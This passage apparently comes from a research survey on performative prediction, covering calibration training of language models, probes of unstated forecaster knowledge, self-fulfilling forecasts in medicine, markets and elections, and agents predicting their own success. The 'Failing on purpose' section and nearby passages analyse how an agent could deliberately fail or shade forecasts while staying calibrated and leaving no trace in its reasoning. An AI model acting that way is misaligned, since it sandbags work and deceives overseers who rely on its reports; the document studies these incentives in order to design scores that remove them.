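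A similar mismatch might explain the failure on arithmetic. If a model gets half of its trivia answers right, it may learn to state about 50 percent confidence whenever it is unsure. If it then gets 85 percent of arithmetic problems right but still states 50 percent, its calibration error will be 35 points, however well it ranks its answers. Jenane and colleagues' Brier-trained model did rank its answers better but was worse calibrated, though they didn't test whether such a mismatch was the cause.

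A model might also learn to be less confident on every subject, which helps on a new subject if the model is overconfident there too. Jin and colleagues designed their own method to use this effect. It pushes the model towards more even probabilities while requiring it to keep fitting its training data. After training on Alpaca, all four models had lower calibration errors on the exam questions than they did without correction. Mistral-7B's fell from 0.335 to 0.082, although its accuracy also fell, from 59.8 to 51.6 percent. Lowering confidence would have made calibration worse on Igoe and colleagues' biology questions, where the models' probabilities were already too low.

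RLCR raised the ranking score on the six other benchmarks from 0.54 to 0.68. Lowering every confidence by the same rule would leave the ranking unchanged, so general caution can't fully explain RLCR's success. The model seems to have learned something general about which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

Damani and colleagues suggest that the RLCR model may have benefited from writing out an analysis of its uncertainty. When they told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error on the other benchmarks rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its error from 0.46 to 0.39. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward. Igoe and colleagues likewise found that, after training, a version of their model that reasoned in writing did no better than one that stated a probability immediately.

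Another suggestion is that RLCR may have learned something more robust because its confidence had to keep adjusting as the model's accuracy improved during training. Jenane and colleagues fixed the answers in advance, so their models didn't have to make this adjustment. But their entropy-trained model's calibration still carried over well, so the adjustment can't be essential.

Their two versions differed in what the model was rewarded for. The entropy-based reward trained the model to report how much its own answers would vary, and that variation may indicate error in arithmetic as well as in trivia. Under the Brier reward, the model had to learn for itself which clues predicted error, and it may have relied on ones specific to factual questions.

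Damani and colleagues also suggest that it helps if a single model both answers the question and judges the answer. When they trained a separate copy only to judge answers, its calibration error on the six other benchmarks was 0.24, nearly as low as RLCR's, but its ranking score was only 0.58. This result gives the idea some support, although the two systems were judging different answers.

### From weather to human affairs

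None of these experiments trains a model on weather and tests it on social questions. Chandak and colleagues did roughly the reverse, training on news about people and testing on established facts, and Igoe and colleagues stayed within biology. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys forecasting systems in weather, finance, health and other areas. It lists calibration under changed conditions as a need for future research, along with methods for handling feedback between forecasts and outcomes.

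Researchers could test how a change of subject affects a model's forecasts by training it on old rainfall records and then asking it about elections and bank runs that happened too recently to be in its training text. They would need to measure calibration and also ranking, which is whether the model gives higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't.

Even a good result wouldn't show that the model's honesty carries over to outcomes it can affect. In all of these experiments, the correct answer stays the same whatever the model reports, so, like tests on rain forecasts, they can't distinguish a consequence-aware predictor from a consequence-blind one.

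In these studies, the model comes closest to influencing the outcome when it chooses which answer to give. When Chandak and colleagues tried the same reward as RLCR, their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 percent of samples. Its confidence was accurate, because that answer was almost certain to be wrong. A real attempt has a higher expected reward, but only by 0.01 if the answer has a 10 percent chance of being right. Giving an extra point for every right answer raises this difference to 0.11, and with that change the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4 percent of samples.

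### What forecasters represent but do not report

A model's stated confidence may differ from what its internal activity would predict. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied this using probes, small classifiers trained to estimate from a model's internal activity the chance that its answer was right. The main model studied was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. Its answers were right about 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence was 93 percent, and about 44 percent of the time when its stated confidence was 75 percent.

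| Model and questions | Calibration error of the probe | Calibration error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster, general news | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster, Sky Sports news | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster, Al Jazeera news | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, general news | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, general news | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probes were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence in every case, including on two news sources that differed from the training data. Better calibration alone doesn't show that the models had information missing from their stated confidence. On general news, Eternis-Forecaster's probe and its stated confidence had almost the same ranking score, 0.756 and 0.758. The researchers had fitted the probe to recorded outcomes but had not adjusted the stated confidence, so rescaling it might have closed much of the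 calibration gap. The evidence that the model had such information is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe had a ranking score of 0.783 and the stated confidence only 0.691. The probe kept a clear advantage after the researchers removed cases in which the written reasoning revealed the model's probability.

In a separate test on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues trained new probes on one set of problems and tested them on competition problems, using a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been through calibration training. The probe ranked the model's answers best, but after rescaling, the model's stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143).

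The probes also detected influences that the written reasoning left out. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the material they gave Eternis-Forecaster. This moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460, the reasoning changed no more than it normally would between repeated runs, but the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5 percent of the 107. The reasoning left out an article's influence less often when the researchers inserted a misleading article. The model followed and cited the inserted article on 81.2 percent of 489 questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5 percent.

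A forecaster may settle much of its forecast before it starts reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the forecaster answer immediately. On 67 percent of questions, it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning, and it stated nearly the same confidence. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. A forecaster that shaded its reports to influence depositors might therefore show no sign of it in its reasoning.

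A probe might detect some of this shading, if it stayed reliable on outcomes that forecasts affect. In the bank example, a consequence-aware predictor reports a 100 percent chance of a run, which makes the actual chance 94.6 percent. If the predictor's internal activity represented the 94.6 percent, a good enough probe could reveal the exaggeration. But if the predictor reported the fixed point at 90 percent, its report would match its belief, and the probe would detect no discrepancy.

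## Forecasts that people and markets react to

A forecaster with no incentive to exaggerate can still be badly wrong once people react to its forecasts. Suppose a model trained to forecast rainfall puts the chance of a measles outbreak in a town next month at 30 percent. The estimate would be right if nobody heard about it. But the health agency publishes it, parents vaccinate their children, and the chance falls to 10 percent.

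The published forecast is now 20 percentage points too high. Over 1,000 towns like this one, readers would expect 300 outbreaks and see 100. The expected squared error, or Brier score, is (0.3 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.13, of which 0.04 comes from the wrong forecast and 0.09 from the remaining uncertainty. If the agency had kept the forecast secret, it would have been 0.21. Publication makes the forecast wrong but improves its score, so developers who watched only the Brier score would think the model had improved.

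Rainfall records could not have prevented this error, because they contain no examples of people reacting to a forecast. A language model may have learned from other text that warnings lead people to take precautions, but it also needs the size of that effect to publish the right number. Even a consequence-aware predictor that reports only its actual estimates needs that figure.

Suppose the actual risk is 30 percent when the published risk is zero, and each percentage point of published risk lowers the actual risk by two-thirds of a point, so that f(p) = 0.3 − (2/3)p. The only forecast that is correct after publication is 18 percent.

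| Forecast | Chance of an outbreak afterwards | Penalty for misreporting | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, kept secret | 30% | 0 | 0.210 |
| 30%, published | 10% | 0.040 | 0.130 |
| 18%, published | 18% | 0 | 0.148 |

The correct public forecast has a worse expected score than the mistaken one and leads to 80 more outbreaks per 1,000 towns. A hospital deciding how many beds to keep free would still be better off with the correct forecast, because with the mistaken one it would prepare for three times as many outbreaks as happen.

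### Whether a correct public forecast exists

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon showed that a correct public forecast exists if the response to it is continuous and the forecast quantity stays within fixed limits, as a probability does. Their proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which requires both conditions and also covers forecasts of several quantities at once. In two dimensions, the theorem says that a continuous rule sending every point of a solid disc to a point of the same disc must leave at least one point where it is.

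Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events is making a correct private forecast, one that nobody else sees. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that their public forecaster must know much more, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half the parents in the measles example trusted the agency, the response would be half as strong and the correct forecast would be 22.5 percent instead of 18. So a correct forecast may exist even if nobody knows enough to work it out.

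Trial and error can sometimes make up for this. Suppose the agency publishes 30 percent for one group of towns, and for each later group publishes the outbreak rate it last observed. Its forecasts would go from 30 to 10, 23, 14 and 20 percent, gradually approaching 18. This works because the risk changes by less than the forecast does. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this condition also guarantees a single fixed point.

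People may react more strongly than that. Suppose the risk is 60 percent without a warning and falls by 1.5 points for every point of published risk until it reaches zero. The correct forecast is then 24 percent, but an agency that starts at 30 percent and keeps publishing the last observed rate will end up alternating between 0 and 60 percent forever. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem says that a correct forecast exists, whether or not a series of corrected forecasts would reach it. Their *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) makes this distinction in reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, who had read the theorem as a claim that such a series eventually reaches the correct forecast.

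Palacio-Vera also argues that the obstacles depend on how people respond to each other. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, so the forecaster's main problem is getting people to believe it.

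All of this assumes that people's response changes continuously with the forecast, which isn't true when they act at a threshold. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives an example that can be read as a forecast of a Covid-19 wave. If the forecast is above 50 percent, the government intervenes and the chance of a wave is 25 percent. If the forecast is 50 percent or lower, the government does nothing and the chance is 80 percent. Every forecast above 50 percent is therefore too high and every other forecast is too low, so an honest forecaster has no correct number to publish.

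A correct forecast would exist again if the government's chance of intervening rose smoothly, however steeply, around a forecast of 50 percent. At some forecast close to 50 percent, the government would then intervene about 55 percent of the time, which would make the chance of a wave about 50 percent too. Officials who argue over a forecast before acting may behave this way, but a program that acts at a fixed threshold does not.

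The forecaster could also give one probability for each policy, 25 percent with intervention and 80 percent without, and both would be correct whatever the government did. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which quantities influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when its conditions cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found an obstacle besides thresholds. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

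A forecaster that chooses between forecasts at random can be right on average despite the threshold, but only on average. In the Covid-19 example, it could report slightly more than 50 percent about 55 percent of the time and exactly 50 percent otherwise. A wave would then follow about half of its forecasts. But the chance of a wave is 25 percent after the higher number and 80 percent after the lower one, so each forecast is far off.

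Unlike the 1954 papers, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives a general procedure for finding randomized forecasts of this kind. It works even if a small change in the forecast can make the response jump, and after n forecasts its error is roughly proportional to 1/√n. However, the forecaster learns by publishing forecasts and observing what happens, so developers who train it only on outcomes it cannot affect can't use the procedure.

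### Learning the response from past forecasts

Developers might instead estimate how outcomes respond to forecasts from records of what earlier forecasters published. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when such records are enough. In their simplest model, the outcome depends on the features of the case, such as a town's vaccination rate, plus α times the published forecast. A model trained only on features and outcomes attributes the effect of the forecasts published at the time to the features. When a new forecaster replaces the old one, the model's expected squared error rises by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts.

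In the measles example, α is −2/3 and the new forecast is 0.3. The records come from towns that received no warning, which has the same effect here as a forecast of zero. The formula gives (4/9) × 0.09 = 0.04, which matches the penalty for misreporting in the table. The extra error is zero only if forecasts have no influence or if the new forecaster publishes the same numbers as the old one.

Records of old forecasts may not show how the forecasts affected outcomes if similar cases always received the same forecast. Suppose an agency used a fixed formula that gave a 30 percent forecast to every town with a low vaccination rate, and 10 percent of those towns had outbreaks. The warning may have prevented two-thirds of the outbreaks, or nobody may have read the forecasts and the risk may have been 10 percent all along. Because no town with a low vaccination rate received a different forecast,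 the records fit both explanations equally well, and adding more towns with forecasts from the same formula would not help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem arises with any deterministic forecaster, meaning one that always gives the same forecast for the same features, unless we can assume more about how the features affect the outcome.

They demonstrated the problem in an experiment that combined real people's characteristics from census records, such as age and education, with simulated incomes that responded to forecasts. When the old forecasts came from a fixed linear formula, a model that received them as an extra input did worse under a new forecaster than a model without that input. The old forecasts already summarized everyone's characteristics, so the model relied on them entirely and failed when the forecasts came from a different formula.

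The most direct solution is to add random noise to the published forecasts, so that similar cases receive different forecasts. In the simulations, a little noise was enough for the model to learn the response. But adding noise causes problems outside a simulation. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that in lending, random forecasts would mean charging people random interest rates. Random forecasts about banks could start a bank run. The model can also learn the response only over the range of forecasts that people have seen, so records of forecasts between 5 and 15 percent reveal little about what would happen after a forecast of 90 percent.

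Rounding can serve the same purpose without deliberate randomness. If the agency rounds to the nearest 10 percent, two towns with estimated risks of 24.9 and 25.1 percent are almost identical, but the agency publishes a forecast of 20 percent for one and 30 percent for the other. If the outbreak rate is 6.7 percentage points lower just above the 25 percent cutoff than just below it, each extra point of published risk lowers the actual risk by about two-thirds of a point.

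We can also detect the response if the old forecaster used a more complicated formula than the outcome follows. Suppose the risk of an outbreak rises linearly with the share of unvaccinated children, but the old formula included the square of that share. Any curve in the outbreak rates must then come from people reacting to the forecasts. This method works only if we know that the underlying risk is linear.

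Both rounding and complexity also require the forecast's effect to simply add to the effects of everything else, at least if developers want to use the result far from the cases they observed. The whole analysis also assumes that a forecast about one case doesn't affect another. Forecasts of measles outbreaks and bank runs don't fit this assumption well, because measles spreads between towns and panic spreads between banks.

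Historical archives are therefore less useful than they might seem. An archive of elections or bank runs includes the effects of people's reactions to forecasts, but a model can separate those effects from other influences only if the archive also records which forecasts people read, and if similar cases received different forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that standard research datasets seldom record past forecasts.

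### Patients, job seekers and house prices

Doctors often respond to a forecast by deciding how to treat the patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam and colleagues, considers doctors who reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for the patients most likely to do well.

Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a certain cancer. Half the patients have a slow-growing form, and 70 percent of them survive for a year with treatment. The other half have a fast-growing form, and their survival rate is 50 percent with treatment and 30 percent without it. A model learns the 70 and 50 percent figures from the hospital's records. The hospital then starts treating only patients whose forecast is above 60 percent, so survival among those with the fast-growing form falls to 30 percent.

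The model now appears to perform better, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with the fast-growing form die within the year. Its ranking score, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died (counting ties as half), rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting this score never falls if the treatment doesn't harm either group, so it can't be used to detect the harm from withdrawing an effective treatment.

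A calibration check would reveal the change at first, because the model forecasts 50 percent survival for a group in which only 30 percent survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model on the new records, the forecast for that group will fall to 30 percent. The model will then be perfectly calibrated, and the hospital will keep withholding a treatment that works. The paper's results are mathematical and do not measure how often real hospitals make this mistake.

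Influence can also make a useful model look inaccurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts models that forecast death with models that forecast readmission to the hospital soon after discharge. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because a model forecasts death, and the patient then dies as predicted. If a model forecasts readmission, the hospital may offer extra care, so the patient stays well and the forecast turns out wrong. Judging the two models only by whether their forecasts came true would favor the first, even though its forecast harmed the patient.

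Zezulka and Genin point out in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that some of these mistakes are much easier to notice than others. If doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma home because a model rated them low-risk, the unexpected deaths would alert the doctors. When a forecast of a bad outcome causes that outcome, there is no such surprise to alert anyone.

Their example of the second problem, based on a recent case in Austria, is an algorithm that predicts which newly unemployed people will remain out of work for a long time. If caseworkers offer less training to people with high predicted risk, those people may stay unemployed as predicted. In Swiss administrative data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get places in the most effective programs, although they stood to benefit most. A model trained on those records would attribute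 part of the effect of missing those programs to the workers themselves. They also found that giving priority to high-risk workers would narrow the gap between men and women in finding new jobs, without increasing long-term unemployment overall.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Malik as finding that the estimates published by Zillow, an American property website, directly affect sale prices. Such an effect makes the estimates look more accurate than they are. Suppose each extra dollar in the estimate adds 30 cents to the sale price. If an estimate is $10,000 higher than the house would otherwise have sold for, the house sells for $3,000 more and the recorded error is only $7,000.

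Options traders began using the Black–Scholes pricing formula after its publication in 1973, and option prices moved closer to the formula's. This happened partly because traders who trusted the formula could profit from any option priced differently. But if the formula was good, prices might have moved closer to it anyway as traders learned from experience, so the better fit alone doesn't show how much the formula changed the market.

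The effect of forecasts is even harder to measure in elections. Some people have suggested that confident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 kept some of her supporters at home. But voters everywhere could see the forecasts, and nobody can observe the same election without them. A deterministic forecaster poses the same problem, and here there is only one case to learn from.

### One forecaster among many

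Most forecasters have little influence because their readers also hear from others. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market in which the public responds to the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by each trader's capital. A trader with 1 percent of the capital who raises a forecast by 10 percentage points raises the average by only 0.1 percentage points. The possible gain from moving the outcome shrinks in the same proportion, but the penalty for an inaccurate forecast does not.

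In the election example, each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 2 points to a candidate's chances. A lone forecaster maximizing the quadratic score could then be off by up to 10 percentage points. For a trader with 1 percent of the market's capital, the limit is 0.1 points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the market's forecast is close to a fixed point if every trader is small enough and none could gain by changing only its own forecast.

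A single large trader can spoil this. Suppose one trader has 60 percent of the capital and many tiny traders share the rest. The large trader does best by reporting 73.2 percent, which brings the market average to 72.1 percent, and the candidate's actual chance is then 70.4 percent. The tiny traders report 70.4 percent, so the public would get a better forecast from them than from the market average. But if the public started following the tiny traders instead, their influence would no longer be negligible.

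*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about companies. It defines performative power as a company's ability to change people's behavior through its algorithms. In its model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and competition and other outside options reduce that power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that two companies are enough to eliminate it if their services are perfect substitutes, much as two sellers of identical goods can compete away each other's profits. A company without performative power can do better only by predicting existing conditions more accurately.

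Competition may protect readers of forecasts less than this suggests. Someone comparing two forecasts of a bank run can't tell in advance which is exaggerated. And a depositor who distrusts the more alarming forecast may still withdraw money for fear that other depositors believe it.

A forecaster with little influence also loses little accuracy if it doesn't know how its forecasts affect the outcome. If the model in the measles example accounted for only 1 percent of what parents read, its forecast of 30 percent would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points instead of 20, and ignoring that effect would cause almost no error. The model would still have to predict how parents react to all the other forecasts, but records of past outbreaks might help with that, since its own forecasts would add almost nothing new.

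A widely used AI model could lose this protection even if no single publisher dominates. Suppose 100 news services with equal readership all publish forecasts from the same model. Each service has only 1 percent of the influence, but they all publish the same 30 percent forecast, and together they lower the risk by the full 20 points. Independent forecasters would probably make different mistakes about how parents respond, some of which would cancel out, whereas copies of one model would all make the same mistake.

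These copies would not necessarily have an incentive to exaggerate. A copy that considered only its own report's effects would have almost no influence to exploit, so the small-trader result would still apply to its incentives. But that result assumes every trader knows how the public responds, and a model trained only on rain does not know this.

AI assistants can also give each person a different forecast, whereas a newspaper prints the same one for everybody. Hardt and colleagues find that personalization increases a company's power to change behavior. An assistant could tell a nervous depositor that the chance of a bank run is 5 percent and a calm one that it is 20 percent. If its developers recorded what it told each person, they could learn how people respond to its forecasts by comparing similar depositors who were told different things.

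## Forecasts by systems that also act

Keeping a forecast secret doesn't stop a forecaster from influencing the outcome if it can also act on that outcome. For example, developers may ask an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, how likely it is to succeed at a task, so that a person can take over if it will probably fail. If no one takes over, the agent does the task, so the same agent makes the forecast and produces the outcome.

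### Failing on purpose

Suppose an agent completes one kind of coding task 60 percent of the time when it does its best. It can make deliberate mistakes, so it can choose any success rate s from 0 to 0.6. If its developers score only its forecast, and it forecasts s, its expected quadratic score is −s(1 − s).

| Success rate chosen and reported | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score | Quadratic score plus one point per success |
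|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.325 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.673 | 0.36 |

Under either scoring rule, the agent does best by forecasting failure with certainty and then failing. Both rules give the highest scores for predictable outcomes, and failure is the only outcome this agent can guarantee.

An agent that learns by small steps might never discover this strategy. At a success rate of 0.6, trying slightly less hard makes the result less predictable and lowers the score, but below 0.5, every small drop in the rate raises it. The pressure to fail is therefore greatest on difficult tasks, where people may also be least surprised by failure.

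The agent's forecast remains honest throughout, because the agent can choose its success rate separately from its report, and the true report scores best at any rate it chooses. In the election example, the forecaster had to exaggerate to influence voters because its report was also its means of influence. The agent's calibration record would be perfect, so checking calibration would not reveal the sabotage.

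*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) considers workers who are rewarded for predicting when they will do a job. It assumes that a worker knows the chances of different kinds of weather and wants to maximize the value of the work plus the reward for the forecast. It proves that if the reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, the worker's best forecast matches how often they will choose each action. If it isn't, some workers do best with a forecast that they won't fulfill.

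The forecasting reward can also change what the worker does. In one example, a photographer expects sun with probability 0.7, cloud with 0.2 and rain with 0.1. Working by day is worth 10 points in sun, 5 in cloud and 0 in rain, while working at night is worth 0, 5 and 8. With a forecasting reward of up to 5 points under the spherical rule, the photographer does best by predicting day work with probability 0.9 and working at night only if it rains.

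If the maximum reward is 10 points, the photographer does better by promising daytime work and going out even in the rain. This lowers the value of the work by 0.8 points on average but raises the expected reward by about 0.94. Oka and colleagues prove that the loss in value can't exceed the maximum reward, so one safeguard is to keep the reward for forecasting small compared with the value of the work.

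### Scores that never pay more for failure

A prediction market on terrorist attacks might give someone a reason to carry one out, and a company's internal market on a product launch might give an employee a reason to sabotage it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied how to avoid such incentives in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009). They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives nobody a reason to take actions that are bad for the principal, the person or organization paying for the forecasts. They characterize all the proper scoring rules that meet this condition.

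Their result depends on assumptions about what the forecasters can do and what they want. According to Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, the model assumes that experts can change the probabilities of outcomes after reporting, that they care only about the payment, and that the principal has a utility function that ranks the outcomes. The model would not cover an employee with a grudge against the company, who would care about more than the payment.

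When a task can only succeed or fail, and success is better, the condition is that G, the convex function behind the scoring rule, never falls as the success rate rises. An agent that brings about a success rate s and reports it has an expected score of G(s), so it can't gain by lowering s. The slope of G at any report equals the score for success minus the score for failure, so the condition also means that success scores at least as high as failure, whatever the agent reports.

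The quadratic rule violates this condition because its curve falls between 0 and 0.5. Adding a bonus of B points for each success changes the slope to 2s − 1 + B, which is never negative if B is at least 1. Damani and colleagues' calibration reward gives one point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty, so its bonus of 1 is the smallest that works for every possible success rate. An agent that can reach a success rate of 0.6 prefers full effort to certain failure once the bonus exceeds 0.4, but one that can reach only 0.1 needs a bonus above 0.9.

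No fixed bonus repairs the logarithmic rule for every task, because the slope of its curve has no lower limit near zero.

The incentive is harder to remove when several forecasters share a market. A common design pays each trader the change in score that their forecast produces. Under the quadratic rule, a trader who lowers the market's forecast of success from 0.8 to 0.5 loses 0.21 if the project succeeds and gains 0.39 if it fails. Adding a bonus for success to the score doesn't help, because the bonus cancels out when the market subtracts the previous trader's score.

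Shi and colleagues show that, with n agents, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay roughly n times as much as one that isn't aligned. They find a similar cost when the principal's utility is uncertain or the agents' possible actions are limited. Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a related conclusion in *Decision Scoring Rules*, that experts who recommend decisions may not profit when the principal's project fails.

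These rules require the designer to know in advance which outcome is better, as do the scoring curves that favor one fixed point over another.

### How well models forecast their own success

An agent needs to know its own abilities fairly well to exploit a forecasting reward without giving up too many tasks it could have done. Recent studies have mostly found that language models judge their own chances of success poorly, even when they aren't rewarded for forecasting.

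Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Another run of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after seeing the finished code. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after the attempt | Ranking score before the attempt | Ranking score after the attempt |
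|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The forecasting agent could read the code but couldn't change it, so its overconfidence can't have been an attempt to influence the result. Seeing the finished work didn't improve the rankings, and the small differences between the two columns could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution may distract a model from how hard the task is.

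Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their forecasts. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the reduction was about the same whether or not the code worked, so the request improved calibration without helping to identify failures. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged work in progress, its average forecast fell from 58 percent at the one-quarter point to 17 percent at the three-quarter point. It went from much too optimistic to somewhat too pessimistic, and its ranking score fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

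Models don't reliably learn from their failures within a conversation. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their forecasts of success, but those forecasts remained too high.

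Barkan and colleagues found that on longer tasks, every Claude Sonnet model they tested became more overconfident as it worked. Claude Opus 4.5 did the opposite in the later study. The two studies used different models, tasks and procedures, so progress through a task may not push forecasts in a consistent direction.

Newer models can predict the results of machine-learning experiments with useful but imperfect accuracy. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs, and asked five models to predict the effects. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the effect right 82 percent of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49 percent of the variation in results. All five underestimated large effects. The models that had proposed changes did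 not predict better results for their own changes than other models did.

### Training an agent to predict its own results

Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success on new tasks. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to output at every step the chance that its current attempt would succeed. The tasks involved simulated households, text adventures and online shopping.

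In one set of experiments, the model trained on recordings of earlier attempts, whose outcomes it couldn't change. On new recordings, its ranking score rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 for text adventures and from 0.46 to 0.85 for shopping. Some of this gain came from using the length of an attempt as a clue. A simple formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, respectively. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and output length, the trained model still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model was near chance.

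In another set, the agent trained on household tasks it carried out itself, so it could influence the outcomes its forecasts were scored on. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not fall. The basic version of the reward weighted success and the Brier score equally, which meets the condition derived above, so the agent had no incentive to fail on purpose. The experiment can't show what the agent would have done if it had been rewarded only for its forecasts.

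The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent that had decided to ruin a particular attempt should easily tell that attempt from a good one. But an agent that gave up on every attempt at a difficult task would look much like one that had learned it couldn't do the task, so the success rate has to be checked as well as the forecasts.

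In the experiments with recordings, Hathidara trained a separate model for each of the three kinds of task. The gains in those experiments are therefore evidence about new tasks of the kind each model was trained on, and do not show that an agent trained on household tasks could predict its success at shopping.

### When one model's forecasts train another

Forecasts can also influence outcomes by determining what another model learns to do. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how other language models are trained. They estimated that testing every proposal in a typical training run would require 25,600 tests and cost over $16 million. They therefore used another model, GPT-6 Sol, to predict how much each proposal would help, and rewarded the proposer mainly according to those predictions.

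The researchers gave the predictor the results of 100 real experiments to read but did not train it. In their method, LM2LM, they periodically ran some of the proposer's highest-rated ideas and added the results to the predictor's records. For comparison, they trained another proposer with a predictor that had only the original 100 results.

| Measure | Original records only | Records updated with new results |
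|---|---|---|
| Gap between predicted and real reward, step 96 | About 2.0 | 0.85 |
| Gap between predicted and real reward, step 128 | — | 0.17 |
| Pairs of proposals ranked correctly, step 128 | 37% | 61% |

The gap is on a reward scale from −6 to 6. With the original records, the predictor ranked 72 percent of pairs correctly at step 16. By step 128 it ranked fewer than half correctly, so the proposer was being rewarded for the wrong ideas.

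One such idea was a change to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's settings during training, for a small language model called NanoChat. The predictor forecast a gain of 0.7 to 1.25, but the change made the result worse by 1.46. With the original records, the share of NanoChat proposals that used this change grew from 30 to 79 percent by step 64. After the other predictor received the real result, the share fell to 8 percent.

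A predictor can be calibrated at the start and still go wrong in this way. Suppose it forecasts a gain of 1 for a large group of proposals. Nine in ten of them gain 1.2 and the rest lose 0.8, so the average gain is exactly 1. If the proposer drifts toward the losing kind, perhaps because they are easier to write, the predictor still forecasts 1 but the average result falls toward −0.8. The proposer gets the same predicted reward for both kinds, so its training doesn't stop the drift.

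### Fresh outcomes are influenced outcomes

Lin and colleagues could restore much of the predictor's accuracy only by giving it results from the kinds of proposals that its own forecasts had encouraged. On the same late proposals, the predictor ranked 46 percent of pairs correctly using the original records and 61 percent using the updated ones. The predictor cannot influence old results, but they may provide little information about the system's current behavior.

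The choice of new experiments mattered too. Running the most highly rated proposals led to an average improvement of 0.017 bits per byte, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, compared with 0.011 for randomly chosen proposals. The forecasts therefore had more influence over the more useful results.

In this study, a forecast could affect which experiments the researchers ran, but not the result of any particular experiment. Mistakes can still go uncorrected under this arrangement, because if the predictor wrongly rates a good idea as poor, nobody tests it.

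Scoring the predictor on the experiments developers ran could also create a bad incentive. The predictor could give every unusual change a low rating so that developers tested only familiar ones, which are easier to predict. The weather app could similarly improve its score by driving away users in the hills. Lin and colleagues did not train or select their predictor for accuracy, so it had no such incentive.

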